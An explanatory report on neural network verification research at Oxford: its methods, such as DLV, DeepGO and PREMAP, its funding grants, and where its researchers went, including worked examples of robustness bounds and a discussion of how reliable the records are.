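# Oxford's neural network verification groups: funding, collaborations and academic lineage

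## What Oxford's verification groups study and how the work is paid for

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, or to find an input that violates it. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values (its weights), which a training procedure sets using examples. Nobody writes down its decision rules, so they can't be checked by reading. Several groups at the University of Oxford began working on this problem around 2016. Some came from software verification, which studies how to prove programs correct, and others from computer vision. British and European public funders paid for much of the work, and many of the doctoral students and postdocs who did it have since moved to other universities or into companies.

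### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input with a very slight change, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a network to misclassify it. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows photographs of cars that a highly trained network labelled correctly, next to near-identical copies that it labelled bird, frog, airplane and horse. In a 2025 talk in Amsterdam, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska showed a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a change to one pixel. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent these errors, because a misclassified input can be nearly identical to one the network classifies correctly. An attacker can construct adversarial examples without the training data, and networks with different designs will often misclassify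 the same image.

To prove that a network is free of this fault, one first has to write down what the fault is. For image classification that is awkward: the right label is whatever a person would say, and there is no formula for that. Researchers therefore settle for a weaker property, local robustness. Take a network f, an input x and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

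The double bars stand for a distance between two images. One common choice, the L∞ distance, is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, L2, is ordinary straight-line distance, which allows a big change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. Choosing ε means assuming that every image within that distance deserves the same label. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and let the user choose the region.

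The definition is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. A network that labels a car as a frog, and does the same for every neighbouring image, is locally robust at that image. A proof for one photograph does not carry over to any other. A change of lighting or camera angle, which alters many pixels by a lot, may fall outside a small ε. Kwiatkowska listed methods for handling meaningful changes, rather than pixel noise, among the things the field still lacks.

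### Proof and testing

Testing tries only some of the possible inputs, while a verifier analyses the whole set at once. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image may go up one brightness step, go down one, or stay the same, there are up to 3^784 variants, a number with 375 digits. Testing can find a variant that the network gets wrong, but no feasible number of passed tests can show that there are none.

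A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Exact, or complete, verification is typically intractable for networks of realistic size, so most tools compute bounds on the network's output. These bounds can be too loose to prove a property that is true. Suppose the network's score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one is (x + 1) − x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The difference is always 1, so the right label always wins. But a method that bounds each term separately finds that x + 1 lies between 0 and 2 and x between −1 and 1, which shows only that the difference is at least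 −1. Since −1 would mean a wrong label, the verifier has to return "unknown". Splitting the range of x into four pieces of width 0.5 solves the problem, because the same method then gives a difference of at least 0.5 on every piece. Branch and bound uses this idea repeatedly, computing bounds and splitting whatever remains undecided until every piece is settled or time runs out. In a real network the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

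The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers heavily, which shows how much weight researchers put on soundness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout, but lost 150 for a wrong answer. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won with α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound. None of the thirteen tools has Oxford listed among its organisations.

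A sound proof about a neural network may not hold when the network runs on a computer. Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and the order of their additions can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that this makes the ideal network the wrong target. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) similarly finds that the leading verifiers ignore these details and so can't rule out a fault in the worst case. It also examines software verifiers that model rounding exactly, but these can't yet handle networks of useful size. Numerical imprecision has also affected the competition, whose earlier rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only approximately. One tool's proof and another's counterexample could therefore in principle both count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed a counterexample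 to overturn a proof only if it met the constraints exactly.

Huang and colleagues wrote that their 2016 Oxford method could guarantee finding an adversarial example if one exists. The method treats images as discrete (a pixel takes one of 256 values) and searches a finite set of changes, or "manipulations", step by step. The guarantee applies to the chosen region and manipulations, according to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021). Completeness also requires assuming that no smaller step within a manipulation would change the label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the method with scaling to VGG16, a large image network of the time, but rates its complexity as high.

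### The Oxford groups

Marta Kwiatkowska, a professor in the Department of Computer Science, leads Quantitative Automated Verification and Synthesis (QAVAS), the group with the longest record in the subject. According to the University of Oxford's *QAVAS* page, the group develops methods to guarantee that computing systems run safely, reliably and on time. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*, she also holds a part-time chair at the Polish Academy of Sciences. She specialises in probabilistic model checking. An ordinary model checker examines every path through a program, or through a mathematical model of a system, to determine whether a bad state can occur, while a probabilistic one computes how likely that state is. Her group's tool for this, PRISM, dates from 2001.

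The group has worked on both local robustness of neural networks and a probabilistic version of it for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The goal of the probabilistic version is to show that, given the training data, the probability that some x′ in the region gets a different label from x is at most a small number δ.

Dave Parker created PRISM during his doctorate, which Kwiatkowska supervised, and still leads its development. He was a professor at Birmingham until September 2022, when he joined Oxford's computer science department, according to his own page, *David Parker*. He studies systems that act under uncertainty, such as robots and learned controllers.

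Alessandro Abate's Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV) is in the same department. It started from control theory, the mathematics of steering a physical system. The University of Oxford's *Welcome to OXCAV* describes its subject as the verification and optimal control of complex dynamical models, some built from first principles and some learnt from data. One of its tools, Fossil, synthesises certificates, which are mathematical objects that prove a property of a system, for instance that it never enters a dangerous state. These three professors' groups overlap. Of the seven papers from 2026 in Parker's *Publications*, three have Abate as a co-author and one has Kwiatkowska.

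Daniel Kroening was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2020, according to Magdalen College, Oxford's *Professor Daniel Kroening*, and worked on verifying ordinary software before turning to machine-learned components. In 2018 he, Kwiatkowska and four younger researchers, including Xiaowei Huang, Wenjie Ruan and Min Wu, published a method for testing deep networks. He now works at Amazon on the correctness of a compiler for AI training and inference, according to FSE 2026's *Daniel Kroening*.

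Researchers in another department, Engineering Science, developed the optimisation approach. M. Pawan Kumar led the department's OVAL group (Optimization for Vision and Learning) and worked on verification with Philip Torr, a computer-vision professor there. In a talk advertised by the University of Oxford (2019), Kumar presented his idea of treating verification as a search for the minimum, anywhere in the region, of the right label's score minus its rival's. If the minimum is positive, the property holds; if it's negative, the point where it occurs is a counterexample. An Oxford doctoral thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks* (2021), developed this into a common framework for existing algorithms and reported speedups of an order of magnitude. A summer-school notice, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), from the STAI CDT, a doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI,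 lists Kumar as being at Oxford from 2015 to 2021 and as a research scientist at DeepMind by July 2023.

### Who pays, and who picks the questions

Most of the junior posts in these groups existed because a particular award paid for them, and four types of award recur.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the UK's public funder for this field. Its programme grants are large, multi-year awards to a team of investigators working on connected themes. They pay mainly for postdocs and the costs of running the research. In February 2015, for example, PRISM's website advertised three postdoctoral posts on the five-year Mobile Autonomy grant (2015–2020), which was on robots. The University of Oxford's *Projects* page lists Paul Newman of Engineering Science as the grant's leader and "Safety, Trust and Integrity" as one of its themes. Investigators write the themes into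 a joint application, so a verification researcher can pursue her own questions within a subject the whole team has agreed on.

An Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) funds an established researcher and their team of postdocs and doctoral students for about five years. The applicant, rather than a ministry or company, chooses the topic, and the council's reviewers accept or reject the proposal. Kwiatkowska has held two of these grants, VERIWARE and its successor FUN2MODEL (2019–2025).

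A studentship covers one doctoral student's fees and living costs. Who chooses the topic varies a great deal. A Microsoft Research studentship and a Santander scholarship funded the 2021 thesis on verification as optimisation, but we can't tell from the names of the awards how much say either sponsor had in the topic. At Birmingham, the topic of one doctoral place was set before a student was recruited. Parker and a colleague advertised the place in 2019 on "adversarially-robust neural networks for cyber security", with money from the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre.

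Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funds projects that start from a commercial problem. A company usually leads, and a university joins as a partner. Min Wu, a doctoral student of Kwiatkowska's from 2015 to 2020, held a research post from 2019 to 2021 associated with one such project, on anonymised data and explainable models.

An ERC proposal is therefore fairly good evidence of what its holder wanted to study. A post on an Innovate UK project is much weaker evidence of the researcher's interests, but better evidence that a company saw a use for their skills. People also mix their funding, so a doctoral student may have a scholarship from one body and a top-up from another.

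### VERIWARE, 2010–2016

Before turning to neural networks in 2016, Kwiatkowska's group spent six years on VERIWARE, short for "From Software Verification to Everyware Verification", which was funded by her first ERC Advanced Grant. *From Software Verification to Everyware Verification*, the project's entry in the EU database CORDIS, lists the EU contribution as €2,060,360. "Everyware" is the writer Adam Greenfield's name for computing embedded unnoticed in everyday objects, such as phones, cars and fridges. The University of Oxford's announcement of the award, *Veriware*, justified the project on the grounds that manufacturers test such products, but never in every situation that could arise.

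The project had three technical aims. The first was to verify devices that cooperate or compete with each other. The team modelled these as games and built PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker. The second was to handle devices that control a continuous physical process. With help from a smaller follow-on grant, the team built a framework that checks pacemaker software against models of an individual patient's heart. The third was to verify systems that adapt while running, by updating the earlier result after each change. A typical property, in the words of CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, was that "the blood glucose level will return to normal in at most 3 hours", assuming wireless failures stay within a given rate. The project's own assessment, in the same summary, is that VERIWARE "fully met its objectives".

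VERIWARE used machine learning as a tool. The proposal was to use it to help with verification during operation, and the team used it to make the synthesis of controllers scale. After 2016, the work turned to verifying learned systems themselves, and PRISM couldn't simply be applied to them. Probabilistic model checkers work on models made of states and transitions, as Kwiatkowska pointed out in her Amsterdam talk, and an image classifier doesn't come in that form. Huang and colleagues instead used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. The later work kept VERIWARE's aim of proving things automatically and involved some of the same people.

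The main record of those people is the list on the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page, which gives the funding award for most posts. It lists fifteen past research fellows as wholly or partly funded by VERIWARE, and five doctoral students as associated with it. Three of the fifteen, Xiaowei Huang, Maria Svorenova and Morteza Lahijanian, arrived in 2015 on posts funded jointly by VERIWARE and the Mobile Autonomy grant. Huang was first author of the 2016 paper on neural networks. By 2020 Parker, another of the fifteen, was publishing guarantees for controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with a neural network). For most of the others, the list gives no sign that they moved to neural networks.

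### How to trace a lineage, and where the records stop

An academic lineage is the record of who supervised or employed whom, and where those people worked next. Most of it comes from groups' own member lists, thesis records, acknowledgements in papers, and researchers' personal pages. These sources often disagree, but they overlap enough that researchers can check one against another.

The mildest discrepancies are in dates. The University of Oxford's *VERIWARE* page says the project ran from 1 May 2010 to 30 April 2016, while Kwiatkowska's list of fellowships and awards gives 2010 to 2015. The ten people listed on the project page do not include Huang or Parker. Lists also go out of date. Kwiatkowska's page has five "current" postdocs, but four of their posts had end dates in 2025, and her group's projects page still places Parker in Birmingham.

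The funding is harder to trace. The list of people puts Huang's post under both VERIWARE and the programme grant, but the acknowledgement in his 2016 paper mentions only the programme grant. Both can be right, because the grants that paid his salary need not all be credited for a particular piece of work. It would be an overstatement to say that VERIWARE paid for the first neural network results, and the records don't show how much each grant contributed.

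When researchers move, two institutions can be credited with the same result. The 2016 paper gives Oxford as the address of all four authors, but Huang, who now works at the University of Liverpool, says on his page there that his group has been at the front of the field since the same method was published. A count of results by institution based on personal pages would include this one twice. Records of where researchers went next are also incomplete. The University of Oxford's *Current and Former Members* page for Abate's group gives next jobs for many who left, including lectureships at Edinburgh, Newcastle and Imperial College London, while Kwiatkowska's list records nothing after the Oxford post.

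None of these documents measures influence. An employment record doesn't show whether a postdoc arrived with an idea, took one from a rival group's paper, or stopped using Oxford's ideas after leaving. Someone trained at Oxford may now use α,β-CROWN, for example, which is an Illinois method. Showing that a person brought an idea from Oxford requires a later paper that uses a particular definition, algorithm or tool from their time there, and even then others may have found it independently.

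## The Mobile Autonomy programme grant, 2015–2020

A robotics grant funded Oxford's first paper on neural network verification. EPSRC awarded the grant (EP/M019918/1) to Paul Newman of Engineering Science. His co-investigators were Ingmar Posner, from the same department, and Niki Trigoni and Marta Kwiatkowska, from Computer Science. According to The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*, the grant was worth £5m.

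The grant's full title was "Mobile Autonomy: Enabling a Pervasive Technology of the Future", but some records have "Mobile Robotics" instead. RSSB's *Mobile Robotics*, an entry in a rail-industry research library, has almost exactly the same vision statement as the grant, so the two names refer to one award.

### Themes and flagships

The investigators limited the programme to robots that move on the ground, including cars, warehouse vehicles and planetary rovers. They described it in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy* as "not a pure curiosity-led research programme". It was to range from basic research to early applied work. They organised it into themes, which were lines of research, and flagships, each built around a physical robot, such as a self-driving car, with a series of demonstrations and a field of application. Each flagship had a leader who worked with the theme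 leaders to get their results running on the robot. *The Engineer* lists personal transport, inspection and logistics among the flagship areas. Inspection meant mapping nuclear plants, roads and railways from a moving platform.

The University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* sets out the original plan for "Safety, Trust and Integrity", the theme in which Kwiatkowska's group took part. The plan was to build tools that check the embedded software controlling a robot. They would check, for instance, that the software doesn't crash during a parking manoeuvre or that a rescue robot locates a victim precisely. Requirements could be quantitative, such as a limit on energy use, and the tools would eventually generate software from them. VERIWARE had done similar work for pacemakers and phones. The plan doesn't mention verifying neural networks.

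### What the partners did

*The Engineer* names seven partners: Ricardo, Network Rail, the Fraunhofer Institute, Amey, the UK Space Agency, BP Global and Nissan. It does not specify what any of them would contribute.

Nissan's role is the clearest. According to the University of Oxford's *Creating vehicles that drive themselves*, Newman developed Oxford's driverless car with BAE and then Nissan, funded first by an EPSRC fellowship and then by the programme grant. The collaboration with Nissan began before the grant. The University of Oxford's *Multi-million-pound boost for Oxford research in 'great technologies'*, which announced an earlier award, mentions a Nissan Leaf that had already driven itself along parts of a route.

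The driving work also led to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The University of Oxford describes this "Oxford Safety Case" as the basis of the UK's code of practice for autonomous vehicles. A safety case can rely on test results and operating procedures, so it doesn't require a proof about a neural network.

The UK Space Agency and Amey worked with the robotics group, but the University of Oxford attributes that work to separate EPSRC funding for putting research to use. The ExoMars project used Oxford code under licence, and Amey, a road maintenance company, was interested in mobile laser surveys that could find surfaces in need of repair. The announcement lists the other four partners without describing their work.

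There is no sign that any of the seven partners took part in the neural network research. Neither of the two main papers has an author from a partner or an acknowledgement of one. The image experiments used public datasets and ran on laptops.

### The five postdocs

The University of Oxford list of Kwiatkowska's past research fellows connects five people to the grant.

| Postdoc | Dates | Funding as listed |
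|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei Huang | 2015–2017 | On the programme grant and VERIWARE |
| Maria Svorenova | 2015–2017 | On the programme grant and VERIWARE |
| Morteza Lahijanian | 2015–2018 | "In association with" the programme grant and VERIWARE |
| Wenjie Ruan | 2017–2019 | On the programme grant |
| Agnieszka Zbrzezny | 2019–2020 | "In association with" the programme grant |

The first three probably filled the three posts advertised in February 2015. "In association with" may mean that the grant paid part of a salary, or only that the work fell within its subject. Ruan is the only one listed as "on" this grant alone.

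Of the five, only Huang and Ruan co-wrote papers described below. Ruan's background was not in verification; the publications on the University of Oxford's *Wenjie Ruan* page include work on tracking people indoors with radio-frequency tags. Min Wu co-wrote the first paper as a doctoral student, but the list doesn't include a grant for her doctoral place.

### From robot software to neural networks

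The theme came to include neural networks because of self-driving cars. In her winter 2017 article *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, Kwiatkowska describes proposals to use networks for steering, finding the road and classifying traffic signs. She writes that the programme grant supported her work on verification methods for these networks. The change of subject made sense, because checking a car's control software would be of limited use if the network classifying traffic signs could get them wrong.

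The theme's roboticists were also building systems with neural networks. The theme's page lists three papers, none of them about verification. Two of these, *DeepVO* and *VINet*, both from 2017, are on using networks to estimate a vehicle's own motion from camera images. Sen Wang and Trigoni co-wrote both, and Wang also co-wrote the first verification paper with three others. He is the most direct link between the grant's robotics and its verification work, although we can't tell from this who suggested the topic.

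The examples in Kwiatkowska's article come from driving too. Adding 11 white pixels to a photograph of a red traffic light in Oxford made YOLO, a widely used object detector, label the light an oven. The error persisted when the researchers printed such altered images and photographed them from several angles. Changing a single pixel, as in the example Kwiatkowska later showed in Amsterdam, made another network classify red lights as green, in one case with 95% confidence. That network had won a traffic-light competition that used more than 18,000 dashboard photographs. A tool called SafeCV found these examples. Matthew Wicker, a University of Georgia student who had come to Oxford for a summer internship, co-authored the SafeCV paper.

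### Searching a region step by step: the 2017 paper

While SafeCV looks for errors, Huang and colleagues aimed to prove that there are none near a given image. Their tool, DLV, starts with a region around the image and a set of manipulations that each move some values up or down by a fixed step. It applies one manipulation after another until it leaves the region, checking the label after each one, and then tries the other sequences in the same way. If the label never changes, the image is safe with respect to those manipulations.

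That property is weaker than local robustness, because the label could change between two stops and then change back. Huang and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent if this cannot happen within any step, but checking that condition is generally intractable for a deep network.

DLV addresses this by repeating the search deeper in the network. A network processes an image in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. After searching one layer, DLV maps the region into the next and uses the Z3 solver to choose steps there that are fine enough to reproduce the earlier ones. In a small demonstration, the team trained a network to decide whether a point lies above or below a curve, then examined a square around one point. In the input layer, all eight neighbouring points that DLV tried had the same label as the original, although the square also contained points with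 the other label. DLV found one of these points when it searched the first hidden layer.

DLV takes shortcuts that make the search feasible but weaken the guarantee. It changes only the values furthest from the layer's average. It treats groups of values as independent, so three groups of ten on/off choices need three searches of 2^10 combinations instead of one of 2^30. It also accepts an approximate match between the steps in neighbouring layers, because an exact match often required steps so small that the computation became impractical.

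The team ran the experiments on a MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory. Three of the networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in a thousand classes (ImageNet).

| Network | Weights | Values DLV could change | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | Up to 150 of 21,632 in the first layer | Up to several minutes |
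| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | Up to 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | 138,357,544 | Up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 in the second layer | Not stated |

These were large networks for a verifier in 2016, but the times are for finding an error, which takes only one misclassified image. The results declaring images safe covered much less. On MNIST, DLV could check every layer and declare an image safe when it changed up to 40 of the 21,632 first-layer values. On VGG16, it declared one photograph of a street sign safe for changes to 20,000 values, about 0.6% of the layer. The network classified another street sign as a "bird house" after changes to 6,346 values. In a fourth experiment, on German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to find a change that made the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

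Simpler attacks could find errors just as well as DLV, so the reason to use DLV was the prospect of a proof. On 500 MNIST images, DLV succeeded for 98% at its most generous setting. JSMA, which follows the network's derivatives and can't prove anything, succeeded for 99% and changed the images less than half as much on average.

Its main rival as a prover was Reluplex, which encodes a whole network as one set of constraints and covers every point in a region without dividing the region into steps. Huang and colleagues note that its developers had demonstrated it on 300 ReLU neurons (a common type that outputs zero for any negative input), while their own MNIST network had 630,016. In 2017, users had to choose between a stronger guarantee for a tiny network and a heavily qualified one for a realistic network. Kwiatkowska (2019) still listed scalability as an issue in *Safety verification for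 deep neural networks* and noted that the finite search depended on assumptions.

### Computing the range of outputs: the 2018 paper

One way to justify the step size is to bound how fast the network's output can change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* credits later papers by Wicker, Wu and colleagues with doing this using a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that two outputs never differ by more than K times the distance between their inputs. If K is known, the step can be made small enough not to miss a change of label.

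In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) based a different method on the Lipschitz constant. They sought the lowest and highest values that a chosen function of the outputs can take over a box of inputs. If the function is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, its lowest value is the minimum that Kumar also searched for, and the label is safe if that minimum is positive.

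Suppose the network has one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1, K is 2, and the score difference is 1 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1. From each end the curve can fall no faster than 2 per unit, and two lines with that slope meet at x = 0.6, at a height of −0.2. The true minimum can't be below −0.2, but it could still be negative, so the property isn't proved yet. The method then evaluates the network at 0.6. If the difference there is 0.5, the same calculation gives a lowest possible value of 0.15 on each side. The minimum must now lie between 0.15 and 0.5, which is above zero, so three evaluations are enough to prove the property for every x in the range. In general the method continues until the gap between the two bounds is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

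When several inputs vary, the method has to nest its searches, solving the problem for all the other pixels at each trial value of the first. With ten trials per pixel, a plain version would need 10^8 evaluations for eight pixels. The DeepGO tool reduces the work by choosing which subproblem to refine at each stage, but the problem remains NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs that vary rather than with the number of neurons. Unlike Reluplex, which could handle only ReLU, DeepGO can also handle sigmoid, max-pooling and softmax layers, because all of them have Lipschitz constants.

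Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and another tool, SHERLOCK, on six small networks. DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average. On a network of 1,000 neurons it took 1.8 seconds, while SHERLOCK took almost 8 minutes. Reluplex timed out on four of the six networks. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex came from an earlier paper and were measured on a more powerful machine, so DeepGO had no hardware advantage. However, each network had only two inputs, which favoured DeepGO.

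The image experiments were also small in the respect that matters most for this method, since only 8 of the 196 pixels in an image could vary. The team trained seven networks, with 5 to 19 layers, on MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% whatever values the eight pixels took, which proved the label safe. For an image of a nine, a different network's confidence could fall to 1.8%, and it then classified the image as an eight. None of the seven networks was safe in every case tested. The ranges are more informative than a yes or no because a user can compare how badly two networks can fail.

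The proof is valid only if K is large enough. Otherwise, the lines can pass above the true minimum, and the method may classify an unsafe network as safe. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating K as the steepest slope seen so far, multiplied by a factor greater than one. They show that the estimate becomes large enough in the limit, but a real search stops after a finite number of points, when the estimate may still be too low. Calculating K from the network's weights avoids this problem but makes the search slower.

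### Credit, and what came next

In the 2017 paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge the programme grant and mention that part of the work was done while Kwiatkowska was visiting the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. For the 2018 paper, the grant supported Ruan and Kwiatkowska. Huang, who had moved to Liverpool, instead acknowledged a graphics card donated by NVIDIA and money from the Chinese funder NSFC.

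Liverpool later submitted the 2017 paper to REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, and claimed that the work by Huang and colleagues "initiated the study of the safety verification problem for modern deep neural networks". Universities have good reason to be generous in such statements, and this claim depends heavily on the word "modern". The paper describes an earlier verifier that worked on a network of six neurons, and Reluplex appeared soon after the paper's first version. Liverpool also presented the funding of FUN2MODEL as recognition of the paper's importance.

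Research on reachability continued after the grant ended. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites the 2018 paper and presents another tool with provable guarantees. At Oxford, however, robotics and neural network verification no longer shared a programme grant. For a later programme grant led by Posner, the Oxford Robotics Institute lists four of its own professors and two from University College London as investigators, but not Kwiatkowska. Her next large award, FUN2MODEL, had started in October 2019 and was about neural networks from the outset.

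## The European grant FUN2MODEL, 2019–2025

FUN2MODEL (ERC project 834115) is short for "From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning". It began on 1 October 2019, while the robotics grant was still running. Only two universities took part, so Kwiatkowska no longer had to fit her research into a programme about robots.

### Money and dates

The EU agreed to contribute up to €2,417,890, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *FUN2MODEL*, an independent copy of the EU's open data. Oxford's share was €2,301,594, and the other €116,296 was for the University of Birmingham, where Dave Parker worked at the time. A University of Oxford page for the group puts the grant at £2.4m, but the currency sign must be wrong. The university's announcement, *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced*, agrees with the official figure. In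 that round 222 researchers shared €540 million, an average of about €2.43 million each, so this was an ordinary sum for an Advanced Grant.

A copy of the EU data from around February 2020 gives the planned end date as 30 September 2024. The department's project page, the University of Oxford's *From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, gives 30 September 2025. A job advert from August 2024, the University of Oxford's *Research Associate on project Fun2Model* (2024), supports the later date, offering up to two posts with contracts until 30 September 2025. The project therefore ran for six years instead of five. The most likely reason for the extra year is the pandemic, which began five months after the project started, though neither Oxford page explains the extension.

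### From functions to models

"Function-based" describes a system that has learned to turn an input into an output. A network that labels a car's camera image "pedestrian" has learned which patterns of pixels go with that word, but it can't predict what the pedestrian will do if the car brakes. That requires a model, which describes the possible situations, the actions open to each party, and the probabilities of what follows. With a model, one can compute the chance of a collision under each plan, including untried ones. The University of Oxford announcement links functions with "narrow" AI and models with "strong" AI, which aims to match human intelligence and would also have to represent people's beliefs and goals.

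The plan brought the group back to its speciality, probabilistic model checking, which DLV and DeepGO had not used. FUN2MODEL was supposed to combine the two lines of work, for instance by using a neural network as the part of a model that perceives the world. *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, the official CORDIS summary, says this would require "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods", which attach a probability to what a system has learned.

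CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's report for October 2022 to March 2024, sets out four objectives:

1. Develop automated methods for verifying decisions based on machine learning, or for constructing systems that make them correctly, with guarantees of safety, robustness and fairness.
2. Formulate a framework based on games for autonomous agents with "cognitive aspects", such as preferences and goals, and for how they coordinate.
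3. Develop a compositional framework for probabilistic reasoning about such agents, meaning one that derives facts about a whole system from facts about its parts.
4. Implement the methods and evaluate them on case studies of safety, trust, accountability and fairness.

The team also promised open-source software, built as an extension of PRISM where that was practical.

### Planned posts and actual people

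In November 2019, Oxford's *Fully Funded Doctoral Studentship in conjunction with the FUN2MODEL project* (2019) described a staff of two doctoral students and three postdocs. Oxford's list of Kwiatkowska's group connects five doctoral students and nine postdocs to the grant. That total is almost three times the planned number, but the dates of the postdocs' contracts suggest that the staff did not grow to that size.

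| Postdoc | Dates on the grant | Earlier doctorate with Kwiatkowska |
|---|---|---|
| Luca Laurenti | 2019–21 | Yes |
| Andrea Patane | 2020–21 | Yes |
| Gabriel Santos | 2020–25 | Yes |
| Matthew Wicker | 2021–22 | Yes |
| Rui Yan | 2021–24 | No |
| Pian Yu | 2022–24 | No |
| Xiyue Zhang | 2022–24 | No |
| Radek Piórkowski | 2024–25 | No |
| Rajarshi Roy | 2024–25 | No |

The nine postdocs' terms, counted from start year to end year, add up to 18 years, or three posts for six years. The dates are whole years, so the true total could be a few years higher or lower. Still, the grant seems to have supported about three postdocs at a time, or four between 2022 and 2024, much as planned. Nine people held those posts because few stayed long. An older University of Oxford page dates Patane's post to 2020–23, but the current list gives 2021 as his end year, the same year Wicker's post began.

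The group divided the doctoral money so that it supported more students. Only Benjie Wang is listed as a student "on" the project. The grant "partially supported" Pascale Gourdeau, Rhiannon Falconmore and Emanuele La Malfa, and Elias Benussi was "in association with" it. Gourdeau and Falconmore started in 2017, two years before the grant began, so it presumably paid for only the later part of their doctorates, after other funding had covered the start.

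Most of the salary money must have gone to postdocs. Eighteen years of postdoctoral work would cost about £650,000 at £36,024 a year, the bottom of the main pay scale in the 2024 advert. Two studentships on the 2019 terms, each paying £15,600 a year for three and a half years, would cost about £109,000 plus fees. These estimates exclude pay rises, pensions and overheads, so they are only a guide to the proportions.

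Much of the grant thus went to keeping an existing group together. Four of the nine postdocs had been Kwiatkowska's doctoral students. Gethin Norman, listed on the department's project page as a senior research fellow, had been one in the 1990s. The same page lists Clare Lyle and Maciej Olejnik as former members, although the list of people doesn't link either of them to the grant. An ERC grant holder can use the money flexibly, and the number of people named is a poor measure of how much research it funded.

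### Which inputs are safe: PREMAP

The Commission's report sorts the results into six themes. The theme of safety, robustness and fairness guarantees is closest to the group's earlier work on DLV and DeepGO. Its main new result is a way to compute the preimage of an output condition, meaning the set of all inputs for which the network's output meets that condition.

Most verifiers start with a set of inputs and compute bounds on the output. Xiyue Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska worked backwards, from the wanted output to the inputs that produce it. Finding these inputs exactly is infeasible for large networks, because each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off in the input region can double the number of cases, and 20 such neurons may give more than a million. Their tool, PREMAP, therefore computes an under-approximation, a set in which every input provably produces the wanted output, and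 an over-approximation, a set that provably contains every input that does.

For example, suppose a network with a single neuron computes f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) for x from −1 to 1, where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and zero otherwise. The condition f(x) ≥ 0 holds for every x up to 0.5, so the true preimage is 75% of the range. PREMAP approximates this preimage by replacing the ReLU curve with straight lines above and below it. The line 0.5x + 0.5 lies on or above the curve throughout the range, so f(x) is at least 0.5 − (0.5x + 0.5) = −0.5x. That is zero or more whenever x ≤ 0, which proves that the condition holds on 50% of the range.

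To find the missing 25%, PREMAP splits the problem at x = 0, where the neuron switches on. To the left of zero, the neuron outputs 0 and f is always 0.5, so the whole piece is safe. To the right, f is 0.5 − x, so the piece is safe up to x = 0.5. Together the safe parts make up 75% of the range, which is the exact answer. A robustness verifier would correctly report only that the condition fails somewhere in the range, for instance at x = 1.

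With many inputs, each piece is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the answer is a set of polytopes that don't overlap. PREMAP can split a piece along an input or at a neuron. It estimates volumes to decide which piece to split next, and it adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the approximation. A user can stop it at any time and still have a valid answer, though perhaps a loose one. The project's list of outputs on CORDIS, *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, includes a 2025 journal paper on the tool, with Huan Zhang as a fourth author.

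In her Amsterdam talk in May 2025, Kwiatkowska described experiments with PREMAP on handwritten digits. She presented it as the first method of its kind to scale to noise in every pixel of an image and to patch attacks, in which the attacker changes all the pixels in one small area. The team varied the size and position of the patch and found which parts of an image were most vulnerable. They also compared PREMAP with the winner of the 2023 verification competition. Kwiatkowska called it complementary to such verifiers, because it can still measure how much of a region is safe when they fail to prove the whole region safe. In other experiments, on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a few polytopes were often enough to describe the states from which a controller would reach a given outcome.

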